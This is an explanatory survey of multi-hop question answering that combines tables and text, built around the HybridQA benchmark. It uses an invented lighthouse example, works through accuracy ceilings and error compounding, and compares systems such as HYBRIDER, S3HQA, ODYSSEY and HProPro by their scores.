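# Multi-Hop Reasoning over Tables and Text

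## Questions that need both a table and text

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer ordinary-language questions from evidence such as encyclopedia articles, tables or databases. Multi-hop questions over tables and text take several steps to answer and require combining facts from both sources. For example, to learn where a league's top scorer went to school, a person might find her row in a league table and then read her short biography. The best-known definition comes from *HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020), which requires that a question become unanswerable if either the table or the text is removed.

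### What tables hold and what prose holds

A table puts facts of the same kind in the same column, so a reader can easily sort, filter, or count them. A program can do the same by running a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers call turning a plain question into such a query text-to-SQL. Tables are also compact. *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (2020) gives the example of the basketball player LeBron James's career statistics, which would be tedious to read as sentences.

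Text can cover more than a table, whose designer has to choose the columns in advance and leave out any fact that fits none of them. For example, a biography can mention that a runner quarrelled with her coach, but a table of runners would not have a column for that. Chen and colleagues write that text has better "coverage", while structured data has better "compositionality", meaning that operations on it are easy to chain together.

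Writers deliberately put different information in tables and text. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, tells authors not to repeat all the data from their tables in the text. The Australian Government Style Manual's page *Tables* has much the same rule for public servants, whose text should comment on a table or interpret it. A writer who follows this advice leaves a number in the table and its explanation in the text.

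Questions that need both may not be the majority of those people ask about such documents. *Representations for Question Answering from Documents with Tables and Text* (2021) studies naturally occurring questions, whose answers may be in the text, in the tables, in both, or in neither. The makers of the tests described here write and filter questions until both sources matter, so we can infer little from a score on one of these tests about how often people ask such questions.

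### Four lighthouses

Here is a small example. Everything in it is invented.

| Lighthouse | Year opened | Height (m) | First keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow Point | 1871 | 31 | Ada Brisk |
| Fenn Rock | 1884 | 42 | Tomas Hale |
| Gull Head | 1859 | 24 | Ruth Orme |
| Stony Ness | 1902 | 37 | Ivo Lund |

Each keeper also has a passage, which is the usual word for a short piece of running text:

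- Ada Brisk grew up in Port Ellery and taught at the village school until she was forty.
- Tomas Hale came from Marl. He was a ship's carpenter.
- Ruth Orme ran an inn in Dunmere, her home town.
- Ivo Lund made fishing nets in Port Ellery, where he had lived since birth.

**From table to text.** To answer "What work had the keeper of the tallest lighthouse done before?", a reader first compares the heights in the table and finds that Fenn Rock is the tallest, at 42 metres. The same row lists its keeper, Tomas Hale. The answer, ship's carpenter, is in the passage about Hale.

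Some questions require finding a fact in the text before looking up the answer in the table. One example is "How tall is the lighthouse whose keeper used to be a schoolteacher?" Only one passage describes a teacher, Ada Brisk. The table lists Brisk in the row for Carrow Point, which gives the lighthouse's height as 31 metres.

Some questions have two conditions that can be checked in parallel, one in the table and one in the text. An example is "Which keeper from Port Ellery worked at a lighthouse that opened before 1880?" According to the table, Brisk and Orme worked at lighthouses that opened before 1880, and according to the passages, Brisk and Lund came from Port Ellery. The answer is Ada Brisk, the only keeper who meets both conditions.

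A *hop* is one step of such a chain. It takes a fact from one place and uses it to find or compute the next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents hops as the nodes of a graph, with an arrow wherever one step relies critically on the output of another. The question about the tallest lighthouse is then a straight line of three nodes. Papers count hops differently, though. In *HopPG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a hop ends when the program has an intermediate answer, which may be a table cell, a span of text or the result of a calculation. By that count the same question has two hops, because the program gets the name from the table in one hop.

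"Tomas Hale" in the first question and "Ada Brisk" in the second are *bridges*. A bridge is an intermediate fact, usually a name, that a reader finds in one source and needs to search the other. Questions with a bridge are *directional* because the search in one source depends on the result from the other. The Port Ellery question is *parallel* because a reader can work out each half separately and compare the two lists at the end.

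### The definition, and how far guessing goes

A question is *cross-source* when the table and text together leave exactly one possible answer, but a person who had only the table or only the text would be left with more than one.

This limits the accuracy of any *single-source model*, a model that receives only the tables or only the text. The best it can do is choose the open answer that is most probable given its source. Over many questions built the same way, its accuracy is therefore at most the probability of that answer, which is 1/n if n answers are open and equally likely.

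In the lighthouse example the ceilings are easy to work out. The passages contain four trades and nothing about height, so a text-only model asked about the keeper of the tallest lighthouse has four equally good candidates. With the table alone, any trade in the world is open. The other two questions go the same way:

| Question | Table alone | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Former trade of the keeper at the tallest lighthouse | near 0 | 25% |
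| Height of the lighthouse with the former teacher | 25% | near 0 |
| Port Ellery keeper, lighthouse opened before 1880 | 50% | 50% |

On a test with equal numbers of each, a model with one source could average about 25% without reasoning across the table and text. The limit also changes with seemingly minor details. If the first question had been about the keeper's home town instead of the keeper's trade, guessing "Port Ellery" would be right half the time, because two of the four come from there.

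The argument assumes that the model has no information beyond the source it is given. This is a safe assumption for invented lighthouses but not for Wikipedia, because a language model may have memorized the contents of the missing table if it appeared in its training data.

It is also easy to write a question that seems to need every hop but doesn't. Trivedi and colleagues discuss an example from HotpotQA, an earlier text-only test. The question seems to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then finding the satirical novel that made him famous. But the accompanying paragraphs mentioned only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model could skip the first hop and still answer correctly. A way of reaching the right answer without the intended steps is called a *shortcut*. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues,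 2020) measured the effect of shortcuts on HotpotQA scores and found that XLNet, then a strong language model, got only about 18 of its 72 points by combining facts.

Test makers now check by experiment whether a question needs both sources. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) had an agent, a language model that calls tools over many turns, try every question once with only web search and once with only database queries, and removed any question the agent solved either way. This filter is sensible but weaker than the definition, because an agent can fail a question that one source could answer, and a lucky guess can remove a sound question. In the lighthouse example, filtering on a single text-only attempt would wrongly remove the Port Ellery question half the time.

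### Three reasons for failure

A model that uses only the table or only the text can fail because its source lacks a fact it needs. No passage gives a height, so a text-only model could only guess that Carrow Point is 31 metres tall.

A text-only model can fail because it has the fact but **cannot locate it without the link the table provides**. The phrase "ship's carpenter" appears in the passages, but the model has no reason to choose Hale's passage over the other three, because that choice depends on a number in the table. This failure can look like poor reading. A model with this problem will often return an answer of the right type, such as a trade when the question asks for one, and score the 25% expected from guessing among four passages.

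The remaining reason is that **the form of the source can make the operation difficult**. Suppose each passage also gave the height of the keeper's lighthouse. The text alone would then contain the answer to the first question, so the question would no longer be cross-source, but a model might still get it wrong because it would have to collect and compare every height. This is trivial with four passages but not with thousands. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting is hard at that scale because ordinary retrieval aims to find one good passage, whereas a count requires every relevant passage. A system that reads a fixed number of top-ranked passages misses the rest, so its total is too low.

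Giving the model the whole text does not solve this. *Oolong* (2025) tests models on questions that require tallying over long documents. On its synthetic half, GPT-5's score fell from 85.56 with an input of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) to 46.36 with 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.94 to 62.42. Newer models have come out since, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still says frontier models have not saturated the benchmark.

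Databases have the opposite problem. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) reports that systems which generate ordinary SQL do well where sorting, filtering and joining are enough, but poorly where the query would need a language model's judgement while it runs. For example, if the four keeper passages were stored in a database column, a search for "schoolteacher" would return nothing, because the passage about Ada Brisk contains the phrase "taught at the village school" instead.

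Two of these reasons, absence and a missing bridge, follow from the definition and limit every single-source model, however capable. The third, the obstacle of form, grows with the size of the source and shrinks as models improve, and a single-source model that can write and run its own code may avoid much of it. So when a single-source model scores far below a *combined model*, which has both sources and can pass results between them, the reason for the gap affects whether a better single-source model could narrow it.

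### Errors along a chain

Having both sources removes the ceiling, but errors still compound across hops. If a combined model gets each of three hops right 90% of the time, it answers the whole question correctly about 73% of the time (0.9³). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that N steps, each with error probability ε, all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, assuming that errors are independent and that the final answer is right exactly when every step is.

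Neither assumption is quite true of real systems. Some questions are harder than others, so errors tend to fall on the same questions. If each hop succeeds on 90% of questions, the chain could succeed on anything from 70% of them, if no two hops ever fail on the same question, to 90%, if they always fail on the same ones. The 73% doesn't require independence, though. The multiplication is still exact if each 90% is the chance of getting that hop right *given that the earlier hops went right*, which is the figure one would want to measure anyway. The other assumption fails when mistakes cancel, as when a program confuses Ada Brisk with Ivo Lund but still names the right home town.

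In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) dispute a broader version of the argument, in which every token a model writes carries the same independent risk of error, so long outputs are bound to fail. They argue that a few decision points determine whether a long output is correct, and that accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Their objection is weaker here because a cross-source question has few hops, and the choice of keeper looks very much like one of those decision points.

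In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues compare a model that performs all k hops with one that attempts only the last. If p is the chance of getting each hop right, the first model succeeds with probability at most p^k, while the second succeeds with probability r regardless of the chain's length. With p at 90% and r at the lighthouse ceiling of 50%, the first model falls behind at seven hops. With r at the 25% ceiling, it falls behind at fourteen. Lengthening the chains in a test without adding plausible wrong answers therefore makes the shortcut more attractive.

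### Finding, reading and scoring

Many systems have two components, which the survey *Retrieving and Reading* (2021) calls the *retriever* and the *reader*. The retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and the reader infers the answer from them. How much the retriever has to do depends on the test. Some tests provide the table and passages with each question (evidence given, which many papers call "oracle" or "closed"). In others, the system must search a large collection (evidence to be found, or "open-domain").

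Directional questions are hard for a retriever that matches the question against passages. "Keeper of the tallest lighthouse" shares almost no words with the passage on Tomas Hale, whose name is not in the question. One remedy is to search again after each hop. The retriever in *HopPG* takes the question and the previous hop's result, here the name Hale, and chooses the next source. Wang and colleagues report that it chose correctly 90.7% of the time from a table and ten texts, so the 90% in the calculation above is fairly realistic for a 2023 system.

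Two scores recur in the cases. *Exact match* (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer after light tidying. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which first puts the text in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. F1 is then 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100, where precision P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer.

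If the reference answer is "ship's carpenter", it is normalized to "ships carpenter", and a model that answers "the ship's carpenter" gets full marks on both EM and F1. "A carpenter" is normalized to "carpenter", so EM is 0, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 67. "House carpenter" is wrong but still gets an F1 of 50. "Shipwright", which a generous person might accept, gets 0 on both.

People lose marks in the same way. *SQuAD* (2016), the reading test that popularised both scores, treated one person's answers as predictions and other people's answers as the references. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A human score of 80 or 90 on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that people got the other questions wrong.

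## HybridQA: a test built to need both sources

The definition of a cross-source question came with a test, HybridQA, which Chen and colleagues released in 2020. It has about 70,000 questions on 13,000 Wikipedia tables. Researchers had already built systems that combined structured data with text, but they lacked questions that required both. They usually took questions written for a knowledge base (a store of facts in a fixed format), deleted some of the facts at random, and supplied text in their place. Chen and colleagues instead asked people to write questions that needed both sources from the start.

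Each question comes with its table and passages, so a system has to search only the few dozen passages linked from one table.

### Tables, passages and crowd workers

Chen and colleagues kept tables with 5 to 20 rows and 3 to 6 columns, small enough to read at a glance, and required more than 35% of the cells to contain hyperlinks. For each link, they saved up to twelve sentences from the opening of the linked Wikipedia article. The average table has 15.7 rows, 70 cells and 44 links. The collection has 293,269 passages, averaging 103 words each.

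They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed a worker one table and its passages and asked for six questions with answers. It took 12 minutes on average and paid $2.30, or about $11.50 an hour. The questions had to require several steps of reasoning across both the table and the passages. In the table, a step could be filtering rows by a value, finding the earliest or largest entry, or moving from one cell to another in the same row. In the text, it could be picking out a passage by something it mentions ("the judoka bearer") or copying out the answer. Each answer had to be the shortest piece of text from a cell or passage that answered the question.

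*MATE* (Eisenschlos, Gor and colleagues, 2021) works through a HybridQA question that asks for the nationality of the driver who finished in position 4 at the 2004 United States Grand Prix. The table lists Jenson Button in that position, and the passage linked from his name describes him as a British racing driver. Although the question says "finished", the times in the table are all about 70 seconds, so it must record single laps from qualifying. Workers wrote questions from the table they were shown, so a model that relied on its memory of the race could be marked wrong.

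### Keeping out one-source questions

By 2020 researchers had good reason to distrust reading tests. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) found that models given the passage without the question still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial reading exercises. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) found that models designed to be unable to combine sentences still solved many supposedly multi-hop questions. The HybridQA paper cites both studies as the reason for its precautions.

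Workers tended to ask about the top rows of a table, so the task page highlighted regions spread evenly over it. Workers also favoured the first few sentences of a passage, so Chen and colleagues wrote a program to locate each answer in its passage and rejected any task whose answers all came from the opening sentences.

The hardest problem was what Chen and colleagues call the "fake" hybrid question, which seems to need both the table and the text but can be answered from one of them. Their example, based on a list of the people who carried Myanmar's flag at the Olympics, is "when is 2012 Olympic Burmese runner flag bearer born?" A reader would seem to need to find 2012 in the table, see the name Zaw Win Thet, and then read his biography. But his Wikipedia article alone is enough, because it describes a Burmese runner who competed at the 2012 Olympics and carried the flag there, and it gives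 his date of birth, 1 March 1991. Chen and colleagues explain instead that the word "runner" gives the answer away because the table has no other runner. That isn't quite right, since Maung Maung Nge, who carried the flag in 2000, ran the 5,000 metres.

Five graduate students in computer science reviewed the tasks and rejected questions like this one. Automatic filters then removed questions whose answer was longer than 20 words or appeared in neither source. Chen and colleagues also dropped questions if a search could find the answer passage from the question alone, without the table. The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Of about 78,000 questions, 69,611 remained.

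Chen and colleagues set aside 3,463 questions for testing and 3,466 for development, which means checking a system while building it. Both sets are harder than the rest because the researchers drew half of each from questions they classed as hard, which make up only 35% of all questions. They based this classification on features such as table size and the similarity between question and answer passage.

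### Six kinds of chain

Chen and colleagues sort the questions into six types by the path from question to answer. The invented lighthouses can illustrate all six if each also has its own passage and the Fenn Rock passage mentions the wreck of a ship called the *Petrel*.

| Chain | Share | Lighthouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Table → passage | 23.4% | What work had the keeper of the tallest lighthouse done before? |
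| Passage → table | 20.3% | How tall is the lighthouse whose keeper used to be a schoolteacher? |
| Passage → table → passage | 35.1% | Where did the keeper of the lighthouse near the *Petrel* wreck come from? |
| Table and passage jointly | 17.3% | Which keeper from Port Ellery worked at a lighthouse that opened before 1880? |
| Two chains, compared | 3.1% | Which opened first, the former innkeeper's lighthouse or the former net-maker's? |
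| Several chains, with a superlative | 0.8% | Which is the tallest lighthouse with a keeper from Port Ellery? |

Questions with a single directional chain make up 78.8% of the total. *LakeQA* (2026), a later test, describes the same scheme more compactly, as three basic chains and three ways to build harder questions from them.

Questions of the most common type, passage to table to passage, use the table very little. In the *Petrel* question, the table only shows that Fenn Rock and Tomas Hale are in the same row. If Hale's biography mentioned Fenn Rock, a reader could go from one passage to the other without using the table. Wikipedia biographies often contain this sort of detail, as Zaw Win Thet's does, so this type is probably the most vulnerable to shortcuts.

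### Three models

Chen and colleagues tested a model that used only the table, a model that used only the passages, and a model called HYBRIDER that used both. All three use BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into vectors for another network to process.

The table-only model is a text-to-SQL parser. It fills in the blanks of a simple query: which column to return, which conditions to apply, and whether to take the largest or smallest value or the latest or earliest date. HybridQA does not include correct queries for its questions, so Chen and colleagues inferred likely ones from the answers and trained the parser on those.

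The passage-only model searches the passages linked from the table, joins the best five, and looks for the answer in the combined text, reading at most 512 tokens. Five average-length passages total 515 words, and many words take more than one token, so the end of the text is usually cut off. Eisenschlos and colleagues calculate that a model would need to read more than 11,000 tokens to cover the question, the table and all the linked text for 90% of the examples.

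HYBRIDER starts with a *linking* step, which picks out cells that the question seems to refer to. It picks a cell directly if the question contains the cell's value, compares something with it, or uses a superlative when the cell holds the highest or lowest value in its column. It also compares the question with every passage linked from the table, using TF-IDF and a search for long shared strings, and picks the cell of any passage that is close enough. If no passage is close enough, it picks the cell of the closest one.

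Three separately trained networks do the rest. The *ranking* network gives each linked cell c a score s(c) and converts the scores to probabilities:

rank(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(x)), summed over all linked cells x.

The *hopping* network starts from a cell c and scores each possible destination d, which can be any cell in the same row, including c itself:

hop(c → d) = exp(s(c, d)) / Σ exp(s(c, x)), summed over all cells x in the row.

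The *reading* network then takes the passage linked from d, with the text of the cell placed in front of it. It scores every position i as a possible start of the answer, g(i), and as a possible end, h(i). For an answer a that runs from position m to position n,

read(a | d) = [exp(g(m)) / Σ exp(g(i))] × [exp(h(n)) / Σ exp(h(i))].

If d has no link, HYBRIDER simply returns the cell's text.

In the question about the tallest lighthouse, the superlative rule would link the cell "42", the greatest height. It might also link "1902", the highest value in the column of opening years, so the ranking network has to rank "42" higher. The hopping network should then move from "42" to "Tomas Hale", and the reading network should extract "ship's carpenter" from the passage on Hale. If the hop went to "1884" instead, the answer would be "1884", because that cell has no passage.

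The full probability of an answer adds up every route that leads to it:

P(a) = Σ rank(c) × hop(c → d) × read(a | d), summed over linked cells c and destinations d.

Training on this sum would have required too much computation, so Chen and colleagues trained each network separately. When answering, HYBRIDER keeps only the top cell at the ranking step and again at the hopping step, which can change the result. Suppose one cell has a ranking probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while two others have 0.3 each and both lead to the right one. The full sum would favour the right answer by 0.6 to 0.4, but HYBRIDER follows the top cell and gives the wrong answer.

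The design suits chains that start from one cell. Chen and colleagues say it covers four of their six question types well. The other two types, questions that use a table condition and a passage jointly and questions that compare two chains, make up about a fifth of the total.

### Scores in 2020

Chen and colleagues report results separately for questions whose answer is in a table cell and questions whose answer is in a passage. They made the split by matching the answer text against both sources and warn that it is approximate. Another 72 test questions need a calculation, such as a count. Each entry gives EM, then F1, on the test set.

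| | Answer in table (1,346) | Answer in passage (2,045) | All (3,463) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-only | 14.2 / 18.8 | 2.6 / 4.7 | 8.3 / 11.7 |
| Passage-only | 8.9 / 13.8 | 25.5 / 32.0 | 19.1 / 25.0 |
| HYBRIDER | 56.2 / 63.3 | 37.5 / 44.4 | 43.8 / 50.6 |

These HYBRIDER figures come from the version that uses the larger of two sizes of BERT. The version with the smaller BERT scored about 42. Adjusting how closely a passage had to match before HYBRIDER linked it changed the score by less than a point. Later combined models have scored much higher on the same questions.

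### Where HYBRIDER lost its points

On the development set, where HYBRIDER scored 44.0, Chen and colleagues measured how often each stage succeeded. The figures were 87.4% for linking, 87.9% for ranking, 89.2% for hopping and 61.9% for reading. Multiplied together they give about 42%, close to the actual score. If each figure is the success rate on questions that the earlier stages got right, it is easy to work out how many questions failed at each stage:

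| Stage | Success rate | Share of all questions that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| Ranking | 87.9% | 10.6% |
| Hopping | 89.2% | 8.3% |
| Reading | 61.9% | 26.1% |

Chen and colleagues describe the errors as spread fairly evenly across the stages, with reading slightly worse. But by this count, reading accounts for 45% of all failures, more than any two other stages combined.

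They stressed that an early mistake cannot be undone later, and hoped that future systems would do everything in one step. Eisenschlos and colleagues tried this for part of the chain. Their system selects a cell in a single step and found the right one 80.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for HYBRIDER's first three stages together. If HYBRIDER had found the right cell that often and its reading accuracy had stayed at 61.9%, its score would have risen only from about 42% to about 50%.

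Some of the reading errors may be differences in wording rather than understanding. Eisenschlos and colleagues found that 55 of 100 wrong answers from their own system had the right information in slightly different words, such as "Arctic climate" where the reference had "Arctic". HYBRIDER's F1 on the development set was 50.7, almost seven points above its EM, so some of its errors were probably of the same kind.

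HYBRIDER also learned from unreliable examples. The workers supplied only a question and an answer, not the cells they had used, so Chen and colleagues had to infer the path by looking for the answer text. If the answer is "British" and the table lists three British drivers, matching the text doesn't show which driver the question was about. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question Answering* that the answer text appears in more than one row for about 40% of the training questions, and sometimes in 19. They also built a simple system that chooses a row and then looks for the answer inside it. Even without their remedies for this noise, it reached 54.0 EM on the test set, ten points above HYBRIDER.

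### How well people did

To measure human performance, Chen and colleagues gave crowd workers 500 questions from the test set, each with its table, and compared their answers with the reference answers. The workers scored 88.2 EM (441 exact matches) and 93.5 F1. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the EM score is about three points either way.

Both figures are higher than the human scores on SQuAD. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the questions with answers in table cells, which make up over 40% of the total. A cell has clear boundaries, which leaves less room for the small differences in wording that lower human scores on SQuAD. So the higher scores don't mean that people found HybridQA easier to reason about.

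Many of the remaining misses were probably also differences in wording, because F1 is five points higher than EM. Some of the questions are faulty too. In *Hybrid Graphs for Table-and-Text based Question Answering using LLMs*, Agarwal, S and Devaguptapu (2025) examined a sample of 100 answers and traced 7 of the 41 errors to the dataset. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore not have scored 100, though HYBRIDER's 43.8 was still far below the human score.

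### Does the gap come from the evidence?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the scores that HybridQA requires both sources, because the single-source models scored below 20 and the combined model scored above 40. The conclusion may well be true, but these scores can't establish it, because the single-source models were not close to the best possible with one source.

The weakness of the table-only model matters least, because for most HybridQA questions the table alone doesn't show which row is right. On a table of average size, a model that always chose the right column but picked a row at random would be right about 6% of the time. The parser got 14.2% on questions with answers in the table. A better parser could do more, for instance by using general knowledge about the names in the cells, but the missing text would soon limit it.

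The passage-only model is a more serious problem. It read five truncated passages out of a few dozen, and it was not trained to exploit the shortcuts particular to HybridQA questions. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a better single-hop reader for HotpotQA, the text-only test that had the Kurt Vonnegut shortcut. It reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. They also found that people could answer over 80% of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs the questions were meant to need. Nobody made a comparable effort for HybridQA's passage-only model in 2020, so its 19.1 is the score of one modest reader, and a good one might have done much better.

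Filtering the questions also made the single-source models look worse. The TF-IDF filter removed questions that a word-matching search could answer from text alone, and the passage-only model begins with a similar search. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied tests made harder by using a model to filter out easy questions or to help people write difficult ones. Scores generally fell, and in the experiments where people wrote questions against a model, that model's scores fell most.

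HybridQA's figures allow a rough upper limit on this effect. The automatic filters removed about 8,400 questions in total. If the passage-only model had answered all of them correctly, along with 19.1% of the others, it would have scored about 28% on the original 78,000. That is still well below HYBRIDER's 43.8%, which would also have risen, so the automatic filters explain at most some of the gap. This estimate leaves out the extra hard questions in the test set, which also lower the score of a model that relies on matching words. The filtering was right for its purpose, because a question that text alone can answer doesn't belong in a cross-source test. But it also means that a low passage-only score is partly a result of the selection and can't serve as independent evidence that both sources are needed.

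HYBRIDER also searches differently from the passage-only model, has a trained ranking step, and reads one chosen passage instead of five joined together. Any of these differences could raise its score without help from the table. A cleaner experiment would train one model three times, once with the table hidden, once with the passages hidden, and once with both visible.

Later work has come closer to this. In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, the strongest reader got only about 10% when restricted to a single kind of source. *Dual Reader-Parser on Hybrid Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2021) compares text, tables and both within one family of models, on questions not written to require both. Using both helped there too, but on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, it raised exact match by only 2.8 points over a text-only model.

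Agarwal and colleagues tested the same model with and without the sources. On 500 development questions, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got an EM of 4.6 with only the question and 55.4 when it also had the table and passages. The low score without sources shows that GPT-4 mostly did not remember the answers, which is a worry with questions based on Wikipedia. They did not test the table and passages separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do with the passages alone.

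The original comparison still shows that no method of choosing between the table-only and passage-only models could have matched HYBRIDER. The table-only model correctly answered 8.3% of the test questions and the passage-only model 19.1%, so together they answered at most 27.4%, even if they never succeeded on the same question. HYBRIDER answered 43.8%, including at least 16.4% of the test, or nearly 570 questions, that neither of the other models answered.

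The same calculation gives very different results depending on where the answer was. When it was in a table cell, HYBRIDER was right on at least 33% of the questions that both single-source models missed. Those questions needed the passages to identify the right row, as the definition requires. When the answer was in a passage, the gap was only about 9%, and the passage-only model already got 25.5% right. A better passage-only model could plausibly have closed that gap.

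## Systems that combine tables and text on HybridQA

HYBRIDER picked one cell, moved to one neighbour and read one passage, and it could not recover from an earlier mistake. Later systems on HybridQA differ mainly in how they cut a table and a few dozen passages down to a size a language model can handle. S3HQA and ODYSSEY select the relevant evidence and let a model read it. HProPro and TableRAG run code on the table and use a model for the passages.

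### Training a better row finder

*S3HQA* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes existing language models on HybridQA's questions and answers. One of its example questions is "Who is the athlete in a city located on the Mississippi River?" The passage about Memphis mentions the river, and the Memphis row in a table of athletes' scores names Philip Mulkey.

S3HQA starts with a retriever that scores every row, and separately every passage, against the question. Like HYBRIDER, it is trained without labels showing where each answer comes from. One example question is "In which year did Walnut-born athletes participate in the Rome Olympics?" The answer, 1960, is in the year column of the Eugene and Memphis rows. But the evidence is in the passage on Chuan-Kwang Yang, the athlete in the Walnut row, where the year column contains 1963. A retriever trained by matching the answer text would learn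 to prefer the wrong rows.

Lei and colleagues therefore train in two rounds. The first round uses only questions whose answer text appears in a single place. The resulting model then estimates, for each ambiguous question, the probability q(z) that row z is the right one among the rows containing the answer. A second model learns from all of these rows by minimising

L = −Σ q(z) log p(z), summed over the rows that contain the answer,

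where p(z) is the probability that the second model gives to row z. If the first model gave the Walnut row 0.8 and the other two rows 0.1 each, the Walnut row would count eight times as much in training as either of the others.

Next, a selector sets how much evidence to pass on. For an ordinary chain, it takes the top row, plus the top passage if that passage belongs to a different row. For a comparison or a count, it takes several rows and drops the lower-ranked half of the passages. A generator then writes the answer, whereas HYBRIDER could only copy text and so could not answer counting questions.

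S3HQA scored 67.9 EM and 75.5 F1 on the test set. Lei and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With BERT as its base, the retriever ranked the right row first for 87.3% of questions. This fell to 84.1% without the two-round training and to 82.0% without any of their additions. Replacing the selector with a simple rule that passes on the top row lowered EM by 2.9 points, while replacing the generator with a reader that copies text lowered it by only 1.1.

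HYBRIDER found the right cell 68.5% of the time and read it correctly 61.9% of the time. The best S3HQA retriever, built on a newer model than BERT, ranked the right row first 88.0% of the time. If S3HQA was right only when the row was right, it read about 77% of those rows correctly (67.9 / 88.0). The comparison is rough, and some of the improvement in finding comes from looking for a row, which is easier to find than a cell. Still, both stages seem to have improved by about the same amount.

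### A graph of cells and names

HybridQA has 62,682 training questions for fine-tuning, but few real document collections have any. Agarwal and colleagues built ODYSSEY, a system that needs no training on the task, and tested GPT-4 with and without its sources as part of that work. They explain ODYSSEY with the question about the nationality of the driver in position 4 at the 2004 United States Grand Prix.

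GPT-3.5 first extracts the key terms from the question and matches them to column headings. "Position 4" goes with the column "Pos" and "driver" with "Driver", while "nationality" matches no column. ODYSSEY then builds a graph from the matched columns, joining cells that share a row and joining each cell to the names and other specific terms in its passages. The cell "Jenson Button" is connected to "4" through the table and to "British" through his biography.

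The search starts from the cell "4", the best match for "position 4", and moves outwards. The first step reaches Jenson Button and the second reaches "British". The third goes from "British" to Juan Pablo Montoya, another driver in the table, who is irrelevant to the question. To keep such material out, ODYSSEY first gives the language model only the rows and passages from the first step, and adds those from the next step only if the model cannot answer. Here the first step is enough, because Button's biography is retrieved with his cell. If the model still cannot answer after three steps, it gets the whole table and all the passages, which happened for about 10% of questions.

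Agarwal and colleagues ran three language models on 500 development questions. The entries are EM.

| Evidence given to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Table and summaries of the passages | 45.3 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Table and full passages | 55.4 | 40.2 | 28.6 |
| Evidence chosen by ODYSSEY | 58.4 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Compared with the full evidence, the trimmed graph raised scores by 8.4 points for Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the three models, 4.0 for GPT-3.5 and 3.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gain is 15 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The trimmed graph also cut the average input to the final model from 7,195 tokens to 3,857, and for a strong model the shorter input may be the main benefit. The trimming seems to matter more than the graph itself, since GPT-4 scored only 54.0 with the whole graph.

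### A program that queries passages

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Hybrid Question Answering via Program-based Prompting*, had GPT-4 write a short Python program for each question instead of answering it directly. Their system, HProPro, gives GPT-4 the table, the question and descriptions of two functions. One function, `extract_info`, takes a cell and a question and uses GPT-4 to look for the answer in the passages linked from that cell. The other, `check`, uses GPT-3.5 to compare two values that ordinary code could not, such as "Beijing" and "the capital of China".

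One question is "What conference does the team won in 2016 belong to?" GPT-4's program goes through the rows until it finds 2016 in the "Years won" column, then calls `extract_info` on the team in that row to get its conference. The program returns "the Southeastern Conference (SEC)". The reference answer is "Southeastern Conference", so the EM is 0 and the F1 is 80.

Questions that start from the text are harder for this design, because GPT-4 doesn't see the passages while it writes the program. HProPro therefore searches the passages first and has GPT-4 replace part of the question with what it finds. In the lighthouse example, "the lighthouse whose keeper used to be a schoolteacher" would become "the lighthouse whose keeper is Ada Brisk", which a program can look up in the table. If the program crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.

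HProPro scored 48.7 EM and 57.7 F1 on the test set. On 200 development questions it scored 48.0 EM, and removing `check`, question rewriting or the repair of crashed programs each lowered EM by 3.5 to 5 points. These drops amount to 7 to 10 questions, too few to show which part matters most.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same 200 questions directly, with evidence from a search like HYBRIDER's, and it got 24.5% right. The reported percentages are consistent with 70 answers in the table, 126 in passages and 4 that need a calculation. If so, HProPro got 36 of the table answers and 59 of the passage answers, while direct answering got 35 and 14. The program's advantage therefore came almost entirely from giving GPT-4 the right passage.

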